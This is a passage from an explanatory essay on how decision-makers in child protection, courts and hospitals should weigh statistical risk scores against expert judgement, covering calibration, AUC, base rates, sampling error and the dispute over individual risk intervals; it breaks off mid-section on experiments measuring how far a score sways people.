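# Weighing a risk score against expert judgement when the score's error is not shown

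## The decision, and the terms needed to describe it

People who decide cases for public agencies, courts and hospitals often have both a risk score and an expert judgement about the same person. A risk score is a number or grade from a statistical model that ranks people by how likely a stated outcome is, such as a new offence or a death within thirty days. Expert judgement is a trained professional's own assessment of the case, whether or not the reasons are written down. Judges may have both in bail and parole hearings, as may doctors treating patients and social workers deciding which reports of child abuse to investigate. The score is usually only advisory, so a person has to decide what to do when the two disagree.

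In an invented case, a neighbour rings a county's child-protection hotline about a family. The hotline's tool searches county records and puts the family in a band where 30 of 100 past families later had a child placed in care. The screen shows only the band, with no margin of error. The experienced worker who took the call writes only "no immediate concern" on the file. Her supervisor must now send an investigator or close the call.

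Either choice can be a mistake. Investigating a family where nothing would have happened frightens the parents and uses up staff time. Closing the call on a child who then comes to harm is worse, and the county counts a needless investigation as a quarter as bad as a missed harm. That ratio sets the action threshold, the level of risk above which acting is better than not acting. Among 100 families with a 20 per cent risk, investigating everyone means 80 needless investigations, which are as bad as the 20 missed harms that would follow from investigating no one. The threshold is therefore 20 per cent. This calculation assumes that an investigation always averts the harm, which overstates what investigations achieve. The family's band has a 30 per cent risk, which is above the threshold, so the worker's three words would have to lower the estimate of this family's risk by more than a third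 to justify closing the call.

### How a tool is built from past cases

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a hotline tool of this kind since August 2016, and its developers have published their method in detail. The tool covers the reports that state law allows the county either to investigate or to dismiss (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

The developers first had to choose an outcome to predict. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) explains that deaths and near-deaths, the outcomes that mattered most, were too rare to use. Over about five years, only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after a call about them. The team settled on two stand-ins, a second report after a dismissed call and a placement in foster care within two years of an investigated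 call. A placement reflects what the agency and the court did as well as what happened to the child, so a model of placements partly predicts official behaviour.

The team then built a table of past cases with 76,964 rows, one for each child in each report between April 2010 and April 2014. It had more than 800 possible inputs, including earlier reports, time in the county jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, mental-health treatment and neighbourhood poverty. The team computed each input as it stood on the day of the call and recorded what happened over the following two years.

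A computer then looks for the weights that make the predicted risks agree best with the recorded outcomes. A toy version with three inputs and invented weights shows the arithmetic:

z = −3.00 + 0.90 (another report in the past year) + 0.70 (a parent in jail in the past year) + 0.55 (a child under one)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. If none of the three statements is true of a family, z = −3.00 and the risk is about 5 per cent. If all three are true, z = −0.85 and the risk is 30 per cent, the same as for the family in the running case. Allegheny's first model for placements used a closely related formula with 71 weighted inputs. For the second version, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, chose LASSO, a method that discards inputs that add little. It kept 126 of the 451 inputs.

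The last step is to test the model on cases that were not used to set its weights, since a model can fit past cases very well and still predict new ones badly. Allegheny's team held back 30 per cent of the rows for this test. Their first split was slightly flawed because siblings could end up on both sides of it. The test cases were therefore not wholly new to the model, and according to the 2019 report, the earlier accuracy figure was too high.

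### From a probability to a band, a colour or a recommendation

The formula produces a probability that the hotline worker never sees. Allegheny's developers sorted the probabilities and divided them into twenty equal groups, numbered 1 to 20. Each group is a score band, a set of cases with the same displayed score. The family gets the highest score of any child named in the report.

A band number is a rank, but is easily misread as a percentage. A score of 20 in Allegheny means the top 5 per cent of cases, and about 55 per cent of those cases ended in placement in the second version's test data. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from an American criminal-justice news site, describes the US federal courts' pretrial tool, which sorts defendants into levels 1 to 5. Fewer than 20 per cent of the people at level 5 pick up a new charge while on release, though a judge might suppose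 that the level means a risk of 80 to 100 per cent.

Words can mislead in the same way. The first Allegheny tool grouped its scores into four named classes, and Vaithianathan and colleagues reported how often placement followed within two years:

| Class shown to the worker | Share of reports | Placed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% |
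| Mandatory investigation | 24% | 22.3% |
| All reports | 100% | 9.7% |

Reports labelled "high" had a placement rate slightly below the average for all reports. This happened because the label depended on the greater of the placement score and the score for a second report, so a family could be labelled "high" if people kept reporting it. A worker who saw the label on a screen would not know this.

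The second version dropped the score for second reports and changed the display. For 72 per cent of reports, the worker sees a bar running from green (1) to red (20), with no recommendation. In another 24 per cent, at least one child scores above 17 and the report includes a child of 16 or under, so the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label and the case goes to investigation by default. In the remaining 4 per cent, every score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, and the screen recommends closing the call. The data do not determine these cut-offs. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the general point that choosing a cut-off is a value judgement, because a lower one catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms.

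### Base rate, calibration, AUC and override

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. In Allegheny's records from 2010 to 2014, it was about 9 in 100 for placement within two years. The rate was 13 in 100 among children whose reports the county investigated and 5 in 100 among those whose reports it dismissed. A score means little until the reader knows the base rate. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014), in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, work through an example with 1,000 psychiatric patients, of whom 100 will be violent. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the violent patients and clears 90 per cent of the others will flag 180 people, and 90 of them will be false alarms. The two psychiatrists compare this to tossing a coin, which undersells the tool, because a flagged patient has a 50 per cent chance of being violent and a patient picked at random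 has a 10 per cent chance. Still, a tool whose accuracy sounds impressive can be wrong about half the people it flags.

Calibration is agreement between the stated risk and how often the outcome occurs. If 100 families have a stated risk of 30 per cent and 30 of them later have a child placed, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If 45 do, it understates the risk. A tool that is well calibrated where it was built can be badly calibrated elsewhere. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a breast-cancer model whose stated risk of 20 per cent corresponded to a true risk of between 25 and 45 per cent in new patients.

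AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome is scored higher than one who does not. Suppose two families that later had a child placed scored 18 and 9, and three that did not scored 12, 6 and 4. The family that had a child placed has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 9 against 12), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Allegheny's second version reached 0.76, and American pretrial tools range from 0.64 to 0.73, according to a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

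A tool can have a high AUC and be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If a calibrated tool's stated risks were all halved, every figure would be wrong, but the AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change. A tool that gave every family the average risk of 9 per cent would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would be no use to anyone. A hotline needs the ranking to decide whom to visit first. It needs calibration to compare a family's risk with a 20 per cent threshold, and a published AUC does not show whether a tool is calibrated.

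An override is a decision that departs from what the tool recommends. If the tool recommends investigating 40 families and supervisors close the file on 10 of them, the override rate is 25 per cent. In Allegheny, a supervisor who overrides the high-risk default has to give written reasons. The term fits the running case only loosely, because the tool there gives a risk band without a recommendation. Closing the call would strictly be an override if the county attached a default action to the band.

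### Three ways of assessing risk

The worker on the hotline used unaided judgement. The legal scholar Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, calls this method clinical and says it sets no limits on which facts the assessor considers or how she combines them. It is quick and can take in anything, including what a caller reveals unintentionally. But two workers may reach different answers from the same call without either being able to say where their reasoning differed.

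A computed score, which the literature calls actuarial, uses a fixed list of factors with fixed weights, so the same inputs always give the same result. But factors not on the list cannot affect the score. In research comparing formulas with unaided experts, the formulas have generally performed better.

In structured professional judgement, the expert works from a fixed list of items but decides how much weight to give each one. As Roychowdhury and Adshead describe it, the assessor collects the person's history, then rates each item on a published list, typically 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for present. She may add factors peculiar to the case. She then explains how the factors could combine to produce harm, to whom and over what period, and gives an overall rating of low, medium or high without adding up the points. On the hotline, the worker would have had to record a view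 on earlier reports, drug use in the home and which other adults see the child before writing that she had no concern. *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk* (2026), a paper on young people in acute institutions, reports that this approach and the computed score predict violence about equally well. The structured method's advantage is that someone else can check the reasoning, but the final rating is still a word such as "medium", with no agreed percentage attached to it.

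### Two problems of credibility

The score in the running case comes as a number with no stated error, which is normal. Riley and colleagues found that most medical prediction models give a single figure, and they compare two tools for patients with brain injuries. CRASH gives an example patient a 59 per cent risk of death or severe disability, with a range of 47.7 to 69.3 per cent, while IMPACT gives no range. How much the omission matters depends on the model. The same team used one method to build two models of death after a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a 24 per cent risk, with a range of roughly 8 to 58 per cent. Without the ranges, the two models' estimates would look equally certain. If the hotline's band had a similar range, it would extend well above and below the 20 per cent threshold.

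The worker's opinion has the opposite defect. It draws on knowledge, perhaps a good deal of it, but she gives almost no reasons. There is usually no track record to judge it by either, since, as Slobogin notes, clinicians seldom follow up their predictions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a tool works from recorded facts, while a person also has access to facts that no database holds and is exposed to noise, meaning vivid cues that predict little. The worker would write "No immediate concern" whether she had learned on the phone that a grandmother moved in last week or was tired and thought the caller sounded petty.

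Neither of these gaps is a reason to favour the other side. The screen doesn't show the score's margin of error, which may be small or large, and the error may run in either direction, so this family's true risk could be 15 per cent or 45. The file doesn't give a reason for the expert's judgement, but good judgement often goes unexplained when forty calls are waiting. Some people follow a tool despite available information that it is wrong (automation bias), and others give it too little weight after seeing it make a mistake (algorithm aversion).

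The two opinions may not conflict, because the tool estimates what will happen over two years, while the worker wrote about *immediate* concern. A child can be safe tonight and still belong to a group in which 30 in 100 enter care within two years. Allegheny's developers chose the long horizon to complement screeners, who focus on the current allegation.

The outcome of one call will not show whether the score or the worker was right. If the supervisor closes the call and two years pass without a placement, that would not show that the score was wrong, because the same happened to 70 of the 100 past families in the band. A placement would not prove the worker careless either, since even a family with a true risk of 10 per cent will sometimes have a child placed. Only a long run of calls, with the score, the worker's judgement and the outcome recorded for each, could show which of the two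 deserves more weight.

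## Estimating the error a risk score does not show

The hotline screen doesn't show the supervisor how wrong the figure of 30 in 100 might be, but she can learn a lot about the error by asking the county for a few documents. Error can come from the record of what happened to past families, the facts held about this family, the number of past families in the band, the use of the tool in a new place or a later year, the choice among equally accurate models, and chance. She can check most of these with just a definition, a printout or a count. She would need the developer's help to compare models, and nobody can remove chance.

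### Outcomes that the records get wrong

Developers can only build a tool to predict outcomes that someone recorded, so court tools tend to predict arrests or convictions, although the judge cares about crimes. Suppose that 30 in 100 released prisoners commit a new offence in each of two towns, and that the police catch 60 per cent of the offenders in one town and 30 per cent in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 18 and 9 per cent. If any input reflects where people live, a tool based on those records will rate people from the first town as about twice as risky.

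Errors in the record can also distort the model even when they cancel out in the total. Suppose that 6 of the 30 placements in the running case followed a parent's arrest and involved no ill-treatment, and that 5 children in the other 70 families suffered unreported harm. The true number of harmed children would be 29, almost the same as the number of placements, but the record would be wrong about 11 families. The model's weights would then partly reflect whatever predicts a parent's arrest.

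Research on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) shows how much the definition of violent reoffending can vary. The VRAG is a 12-item scoring sheet based on 618 violent offenders from a secure hospital in Ontario, and it sorts people into nine bands. Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, list eight earlier follow-ups of the tool. Some counted charges, others counted convictions, and one relied on self-reports. One study followed people for one year and another for just over seven. The share of people who reoffended violently ranged from 13 to 48 per cent, and nobody can say how much of that spread comes from differences in how reoffending was counted.

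Checking more sources finds violence that conviction records miss. Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, followed patients discharged from medium-secure psychiatric units in England and Wales. They interviewed staff who knew each patient, read the case notes and checked the police computer. They found that 54 of 387 patients (14 per cent) had been violent within six months. Counting only convictions would have left out any incident that staff dealt with themselves.

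The supervisor should ask for the written definition of the outcome, the period it covers and the number of events that came from each source. It would be even better if somebody checked a sample of old files against the recorded outcomes. She also needs to know what the agency did in those past cases, because a placement rate among investigated families describes what happens after an investigation, and she is considering closing the call without one. A band label such as "high risk" gives none of this information, so a reader is likely to think of harm even if the developers meant placement.

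### Blank and wrong inputs

The toy formula in the previous section gave a risk of 30 per cent to a family with another report in the past year, a parent recently in jail and a child under one. If the parent was jailed in a neighbouring county, the search finds no record and the jail bracket counts as 0. That lowers z from −0.85 to −1.55 and the risk to about 17.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent threshold. The family appears in a lower band, with no sign that a record is missing.

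Treating a blank as a "no" is common in research too. Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2026), in *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk*, studied 517 young people arriving at eight Norwegian institutions. Staff completed a 12-item checklist for each arrival and could answer "don't know", which they did for 15.5 per cent of arrivals on the suspicion item and 43.3 per cent on the severe trauma item. On 11 of the 12 items, violence or threats were more frequent after a "don't know" than after a "no". On the lack of empathy item, violence or threats followed 17.4 per cent of "don't know" answers (28 of 161) and 6.5 per cent of "no" answers (18 of 278).

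The evidence is weaker than it looks from those two percentages. After the team adjusted for sex and type of institution, the association was still in the same direction for nine items, but only lack of empathy was statistically significant. Twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result by chance nearly half the time. The study therefore doesn't establish that a blank is a warning sign, though it also doesn't support treating one as a good sign.

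Some tools adjust the total when items are missing. The VRAG's developers, for example, publish a formula that scales it up. Rossegger and colleagues used this formula and excluded only men with five or more missing items, so their study could include scores based on as few as eight of the twelve items, which would look the same on paper as complete scores.

Wrong entries need different treatment from blanks. The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that raters also made ordinary mistakes in the past cases, so each band's outcome rate already reflects them. Adding an allowance for rating error would count it twice. But this holds only while the mistakes stay the same. If a county renames a database field or loses its link to the jail records after the tool goes live, the band rates do not reflect the new error.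 A fault of this general kind once gave Allegheny's call screeners wrong scores.

The printout to ask for lists every input for this family and marks the blanks. The county should also be able to state its rule for blanks and how often each input was blank in the past cases.

### Few past cases in the band

A rate of 30 per cent can come from 6 families out of 20 or from 3,000 out of 10,000, and the band looks the same on the screen. A formula that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 shows how much the difference matters:

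range = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of past cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent range (this is not the z in the toy formula). In the running case, p = 0.30 and n = 100. The part before the ± sign is 0.30 + 0.0192 = 0.3192, the part after it is 1.96 × 0.0469 = 0.0919, and the divisor is 1.0384. The range runs from 0.2273 / 1.0384 to 0.4111 / 1.0384, or about 22 to 40 per cent.

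| Past families in the band | Placed | 95% range for the band's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 29% to 31% |

The range estimates the long-run placement rate of families in this band. If the county drew many samples of 100 such families and calculated a range from each, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain that rate. This does not mean that this family's own risk has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 22 and 40 per cent. The range also does not account for mislabelled outcomes, blank inputs or a change of county. Sampling error alone would probably not bring the band's rate below the 20 per cent threshold with 100 past families, but it easily could with 20.

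The bands at the ends of a scale often contain the fewest people, and they lead to the most drastic decisions. Only nine people in the VRAG's Ontario sample fell into the top band. All nine reoffended, so the published rate was 100 per cent, but Wilson's formula gives a range of 70 to 100 per cent. None of the 11 people in the bottom band reoffended, and the range for that band is 0 to 26 per cent.

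Developers can narrow these ranges by assuming that risk rises steadily from band to band, so that data from neighbouring bands help estimate the risk in each one. Imrey and Dawid did this for the VRAG, and the bottom band's range shrank to between 2 and 6 per cent. The top band's new range was 76 to 89 per cent, which excludes the 100 per cent that the Ontario researchers observed in nine people. The new range may well be an improvement, since nine people are too few to justify certainty, but it depends partly on the assumption that risk rises steadily.

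Imrey and Dawid warn that even a proper range tends to be too narrow when developers calculate the rates from the same cases they used to choose the inputs and weights. Siblings can also make the range too narrow, because 100 children from 60 families provide less information than 100 unrelated children would. The supervisor should therefore ask how many past cases fell in the band on the screen and how many of those had the outcome, counting only cases that weren't used to build the model.

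### A new place or a later year

The VRAG offers an unusually clear test of how a risk tool performs in a new place. Rossegger and colleagues scored 206 men who had committed violent or sexual offences in the Swiss canton of Zurich and followed each for seven years after release. They matched the original study on 12 points of design, including the sex of the offenders, the type of offence and the length of follow-up. The AUC was 0.72, which the team considered good, but the tool did less well at predicting the rate of reoffending in each risk band.

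| VRAG band | Ontario: people | Ontario: reoffended | Zurich: people | Zurich: reoffended | 95% range for the Zurich rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0% | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 71 | 8% | 10 | 10% | 1% to 38% |
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 22 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 4 | 111 | 17% | 41 | 10% | 3% to 22% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 41 | 15% | 6% to 28% |
| 6 | 96 | 44% | 43 | 19% | 9% to 32% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 34 | 32% | 19% to 49% |
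| 8 | 29 | 76% | 8 | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 7 | 43% | 14% to 77% |

In five of the nine bands, the published rate lies outside the range for Zurich. At the Ontario rates, about 75 of the Zurich men would have reoffended violently, but 37 did. The tool ranked the men reasonably well, but a judge who relied on the published percentages would have overestimated their risk by a factor of two.

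Part of the gap may come from the records. Swiss criminal records show a charge only while the person is under investigation, so the Zurich count would miss charges that prosecutors later dropped. Therapy, which courts had ordered for 64 per cent of the men, may also explain some of the gap. But wide variation is normal for this tool, and the share of people in band 7 who reoffended ranged from 29 to 80 per cent across the eight earlier follow-ups. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, does not find such differences surprising, because social, economic and political conditions affect how often people are violent.

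A risk score can become less accurate over time, just as it can when used in a different place. Imrey and Dawid note that scores "age out" as violence becomes more or less common, and that a tool may need fresh data even where it once worked well.

A tool can also be right on average and wrong for a particular group. COMPAS is a commercial American tool that uses 137 questions to give defendants a score from 1 to 10. The Royal Statistical Society's *Algorithms in the Justice System* (2018) argues that the fair test of such a tool is whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate. COMPAS treated black and white defendants alike by that test, but the Society cites a separate analysis that found women's scores overstated their risk compared with men's.

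Banding makes poor calibration hard to notice, because higher bands usually still have worse outcomes than lower ones, so the labels look sensible. The agency can check calibration with a table like the one above for its own recent cases, showing the stated rate, the observed rate and the number of people in each band. If the county has no such table, a rougher check is to add up the stated risks of all last year's families and compare the total with the number of placements that followed. If the risks add up to 90 and there were 60 placements, scaling the family's 30 per cent down by the same proportion gives 20 per cent, which is the action threshold.

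### Why a fair AUC leaves many false alarms

Vendors and developers usually quote an AUC, and a figure around 0.7 sounds respectable. Consider a tool that flags 70 per cent of the people who will have the outcome (its sensitivity) and clears 70 per cent of those who will not (its specificity). A yes-or-no flag with these figures has an AUC of 0.70. Now apply it to 1,000 people with a base rate of 10 per cent:

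- 100 people will have the outcome, and the tool flags 70 of them.
- 900 people will not, and the tool flags 270 of them.
- Of the 340 people with a flag, 70 will have the outcome, which is about 21 per cent.

Nearly four in five flags are false alarms. With the same tool and the same AUC of 0.70, about half of the flags would be correct if the base rate were 30 per cent, and fewer than 5 per cent would be correct if it were 2 per cent.

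Coid and colleagues write that clinicians must expect three in ten predictions to be wrong even with the best instruments. The invented tool has the same error rate, misclassifying 300 of the 1,000 people. But that rate covers everyone the tool assesses. The person before the court or the agency has usually been flagged, and the tool is wrong about 79 per cent of the people it flags. The overall error rate is also a poor way to judge a tool. Only 14 per cent of Coid's patients were violent in the first six months, so predicting that nobody would be violent would have been wrong for just 14 per cent of patients, but would have missed every violent one.

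AUC measures how well a tool ranks people within one population, so the Royal Statistical Society goes too far in arguing that it is not a meaningful measure for prediction at all. The Society's reason is that AUC stays constant across base rates only under conditions that there is no reason to expect predictive tools to meet. That is a good reason not to apply a figure published for one place to another.

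A flag from the invented tool would barely justify an investigation, because a 21 per cent risk is just above the 20 per cent action threshold. It would not justify treating the parents as if they had harmed their child. The figure to request is the share of people in the same score band, or above the same cut-off, who went on to have the outcome.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a gap between claimed and measured accuracy is a model used in American hospitals to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

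Sepsis developed in 7 per cent of the stays. At the alert level examined, the model raised an alarm in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the alarms were correct. Hospitals had installed the model widely before outsiders published a test on this scale.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) later tested the model on further Michigan patients. For predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. When the team also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Some of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors had already acted, such as an order for a test. Epic has since released a revised version that hospitals can fit to their own patients, so these figures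 describe the older model and do not settle how well the newer one works.

The same problem arises outside hospitals. Coid and colleagues scored patients on the clinical items of a standard violence checklist, such as instability and violent thoughts. The AUC was 0.67 when they used scores from one six-month period to predict violence in the next, and 0.82 when they compared scores with violence in the same period. The second comparison suited their aim, which was to find causes that treatment could address. But a buyer who took 0.82 as the accuracy of a forecast would overestimate how well the score predicts violence, so anyone offered an AUC should ask when the developers took the score and when the outcome happened.

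### Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models can give different scores to the same person. It is easy to overlook, because an agency normally installs one model and never sees the others. An invented set of 400 past families shows how it comes about:

| Parent in jail in the past year | Earlier report | Families | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|
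| No | No | 100 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 40 |

One developer builds a tool that uses only the jail record. Among the 200 families with a parent in jail, 60 had a child placed, so the tool gives such families a risk of 30 per cent and the rest 11 per cent. A second tool uses only earlier reports and gives the same two percentages. The tools have the same AUC, and each is perfectly calibrated on these families. Yet a family with a parent in jail and no earlier report gets 30 per cent from the first tool and 11 per cent from the second. The supervisor would investigate or close the call depending on which tool the county had bought.

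A better tool would use both facts here and give the family 20 per cent. With hundreds of inputs, nobody can divide the families so finely, and the choice between models becomes partly arbitrary. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the method Allegheny's developers used to select inputs tends to keep one and discard the other, and a slightly different sample could have led it to keep the other.

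Two people can get different answers from the same data and inputs without either making a mistake. In Mossman's story, the sisters Mary and Kathy bet on whether pennies from nine jars came from the Denver mint, and the counts for the jars are those of the nine VRAG bands. Mary treats each jar separately and considers 17 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny from jar 4 is from Denver. Kathy knows that Denver pennies became rarer over the years, so she fits a curve through all the jars. She would gladly buy the ticket at 17 cents, because she puts jar 4's proportion of Denver pennies between 16 and 24 per cent.

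Imrey and Dawid accept that different instruments may classify the same person differently, and that there may be no objective reason to prefer one of them. A developer can measure the problem by rebuilding the model many times on resampled past cases and recording how much a family's score changes. The agency should ask for that spread, and for the share of families that cross the cut-off between rebuilds. Score bands can exaggerate or hide such disagreement. Two nearly identical probabilities may fall on either side of the line between 17 and 18, where Allegheny's high-risk default begins, while two quite different ones may share the top band.

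### Chance, and what a band cannot reveal about its members

Even if the county had complete and correct records on a million past families, and the band's rate were exactly 30 per cent, the supervisor still would not know whether this family's child would enter care. The Royal Statistical Society separates uncertainty about an event from uncertainty about its probability. More data reduce the uncertainty about the probability but not about the event, just as a gambler who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss.

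The county also cannot tell from a band's placement rate how much risk varies between the families in it. A rate of 30 per cent might describe 100 families who each have a 30 per cent risk, or 30 families who are certain to have a child placed and 70 who are certain not to. Imrey and Dawid show that records with one outcome per person cannot distinguish these two cases. In either case, if two families are picked at random from a large band, the chance that both will have a child placed is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, the chance that exactly one will is 42 per cent and the chance that neither will is 49 per cent. Adding more families to the records would not help the county tell the two cases apart.

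Only repeated observation of the same people could separate the two. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures, which recur often enough for a patient to have his own rate. Researchers have also interviewed 132 mentally ill people every week about violence and other events in their lives. A county can observe the same two years of a childhood only once. For this reason Imrey and Dawid distinguish individualised risk, the rate among people who share the person's score, from individual risk, which would belong to this person alone. Every risk score gives an individualised risk, even though people speak of "her risk".

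### Can one person's score carry a margin of error?

That distinction is central to a dispute that began in 2007. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) wrote that tools built from groups were informing life-and-death decisions about individuals, and asked how precise the estimates were in an individual case. In their original paper of the same year, they had used Wilson's formula to answer this question. They set n to the number of people in the band for a group, as usual, and to 1 for an individual.

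In the running case this gives (0.30 + 1.9208 ± 1.96 × 1.0819) / 4.8416, or about 2 to 90 per cent. For the fifth band of the VRAG, the three psychologists obtained 27 to 44 per cent for the group and 3 to 91 per cent for the individual. They took the second range to contain, with 95 per cent certainty, one offender's probability of reoffending. They concluded that such wide margins made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. The argument influenced two later writers, quoted by Mossman, who advised forensic clinicians to stop reporting individual estimates. In 2013 Hart and Cooke suggested that courts might have to exclude such tools as evidence.

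The critics first object that no real data could match the calculation's inputs. Setting n to 1 and p to 0.30 describes one family of which three-tenths had a child placed, but the rate for a single family can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

The method still fails when it uses a real outcome, because the formula relies on an approximation that does not hold for very small samples. With n = 1, the range is 0 to 79 per cent for a family without a placement and 21 to 100 per cent for a family with one. If the true risk is 20 per cent, the range includes it only when there is no placement, which happens four times in five. As Imrey and Dawid point out, this "95 per cent" range would be right only 80 per cent of the time.

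Their most important objection is that the formula estimates the rate in the group that supplied the data, whatever the value of n. A smaller n describes an estimate of the band's rate from less data, never an estimate of one member's own risk. The range of 2 to 90 per cent therefore means nothing for this family. The supervisor has seen the outcomes of 100 families in the band, and the calculation ignores 99 of them.

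Hart and his colleagues illustrated their method with a pack of cards. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so he wins three deals in four, but they gave a range of 12 to 99 per cent for a single deal. The player is uncertain about the next card but not about the probability of winning, which is exactly 75 per cent because he knows what is in the pack. According to the Royal Statistical Society, the psychologists confused uncertainty about the card with uncertainty about the probability, and wrongly concluded that nobody could estimate the odds.

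In 2010 Cooke and Michie tried another formula, taken from a method for continuous measurements such as height. The formula does not work for outcomes that either happen or don't. In 2013 Hart and Cooke used a valid method on 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom had failed by the study's definition. The resulting ranges were genuine and wide, but Imrey and Dawid show that they described the group of people with a given score. They would have narrowed with more data. The result justifies caution about tools based on 90 people, but it is weak evidence about tools in general.

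Mossman also argues that a decision calls for a single best estimate. The sisters in his story each need one because they are setting a price rather than predicting the next penny. The supervisor is in much the same position. Closing the call risks a harm that counts as four needless investigations, so at a 30 per cent risk its expected loss is 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, against 0.70 for investigating. These figures would be the same if the band's true rate were equally likely to be 20 or 40 per cent. For a choice like this, a wide range centred on 30 per cent therefore gives the same answer as a narrow one. An error that moves the estimate itself, such as a missing jail record or a tool that overstates risk by half, can reverse the decision, so checking calibration and inputs is more urgent than checking the width of the range.

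The critics are right about the formula. The n = 1 interval should not appear in a report to a court, and a lawyer who meets one should challenge it. Imrey and Dawid also point out that the demand behind the interval, that a method give a narrow range for a person's individual risk, would rule out every method. That includes the judgement of the worker who took the call.

### The objections that survive

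Several criticisms of risk scores do not depend on the faulty interval. Imrey and Dawid list some: small samples, instruments that disagree with each other, scores that go out of date, use in places unlike the one where the developers worked, and discrimination built into the inputs. They also doubt that many people would ignore a physical incapacity or a brain lesion because the scoring sheet has no line for it. Mossman agrees that factors outside the tool can matter, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to adjust the score, because statistical methods have typically done better than unaided judgement. He adds that people may have moral objections to confining someone on the basis of betting odds, even if the arithmetic is sound.

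The most serious remaining objection is that the estimate depends on the choice of reference group. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails his other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Suppose the first figure is 10 per cent and the second is 40 per cent. Both figures are correct, and each is a reasonable estimate for someone who has only that information. A good estimate would account for both Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how to combine them.

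The family on the hotline also belongs to many groups. Of the past families in its score band, 30 per cent had a child placed. The rate may be 15 per cent among families whom a neighbour reported, and 45 per cent among those with a child under one. No formula picks out the right group, and narrowing it to families who match on every known fact soon leaves too few to give a reliable rate. Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to some body of information, so two people with different information can give different figures without either being wrong. The supervisor should ask which facts define the group behind the score, and which relevant facts about this family it leaves out.

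Learning more about a case can also make a previously reasonable estimate unsuitable for it. Once someone learns that Karl is unusually bright, the failure rate of all students is no longer the right estimate for him, although it is still correct for the group. If the hotline worker heard that a grandmother had moved in, 30 per cent would still be the correct rate for the band, but it might no longer be the best estimate for this family.

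## Why a score is believed when its error is hidden

The supervisor can know all this about the family's 30 per cent and still treat the figure as a fact. There are four plausible explanations. An exact number may look carefully measured. The score may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people do not move far enough. People may be unable to tell how accurate the tool or their own judgement is. A decision that follows the score may be easier to defend if it turns out badly.

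Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If exact figures mislead people, the county could round them. If the score anchors workers' estimates, they could write down their own before seeing it. If people cannot judge accuracy, they need to learn what happened in past cases. If they are protecting themselves, the county has to change how it reviews decisions that go wrong.

### How far a score moves people

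In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen measured how much a score changes people's estimates of risk. They built a simple tool from the records of 47,141 American defendants released before trial, 29.8 per cent of whom missed a court date or were arrested again. The tool's AUC was 0.67, similar to that of tools used in real courts. Green and Chen then recruited 554 people online, who each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of breaking the terms of release. A randomly chosen group also saw the tool's estimate.

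Their measure of influence compares three numbers for each defendant:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

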